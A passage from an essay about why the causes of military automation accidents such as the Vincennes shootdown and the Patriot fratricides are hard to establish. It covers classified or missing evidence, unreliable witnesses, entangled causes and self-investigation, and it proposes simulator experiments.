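Some of the evidence is secret or lost. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the board said there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot accidents. Investigators could not reconstruct what the captain of the Vincennes and his senior officers had done at their consoles. Witnesses' memories were also unreliable. One supervisor remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet, but the investigators concluded that it was at that altitude while falling, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

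Investigators also cannot easily separate the effects of the interface from those of training and command pressure. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the loss of the Tornado. The inquiry named eight contributing factors. If removing any one of them would have saved the aircraft, calling the display or the training the main cause would be partly a matter of judgement.

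The armed forces were also largely investigating themselves, and they assigned blame differently. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action against anyone on the Vincennes. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley considers an example of hindsight bias.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by replaying the accidents in a simulator. Some crews would see altitude on the large screen and others would not, and half of each group would first train on false alarms. The Navy has already reconstructed part of the Vincennes shootdown on a full-scale model of the Aegis system, but to brief Crowe and the defence secretary, not to compare displays.
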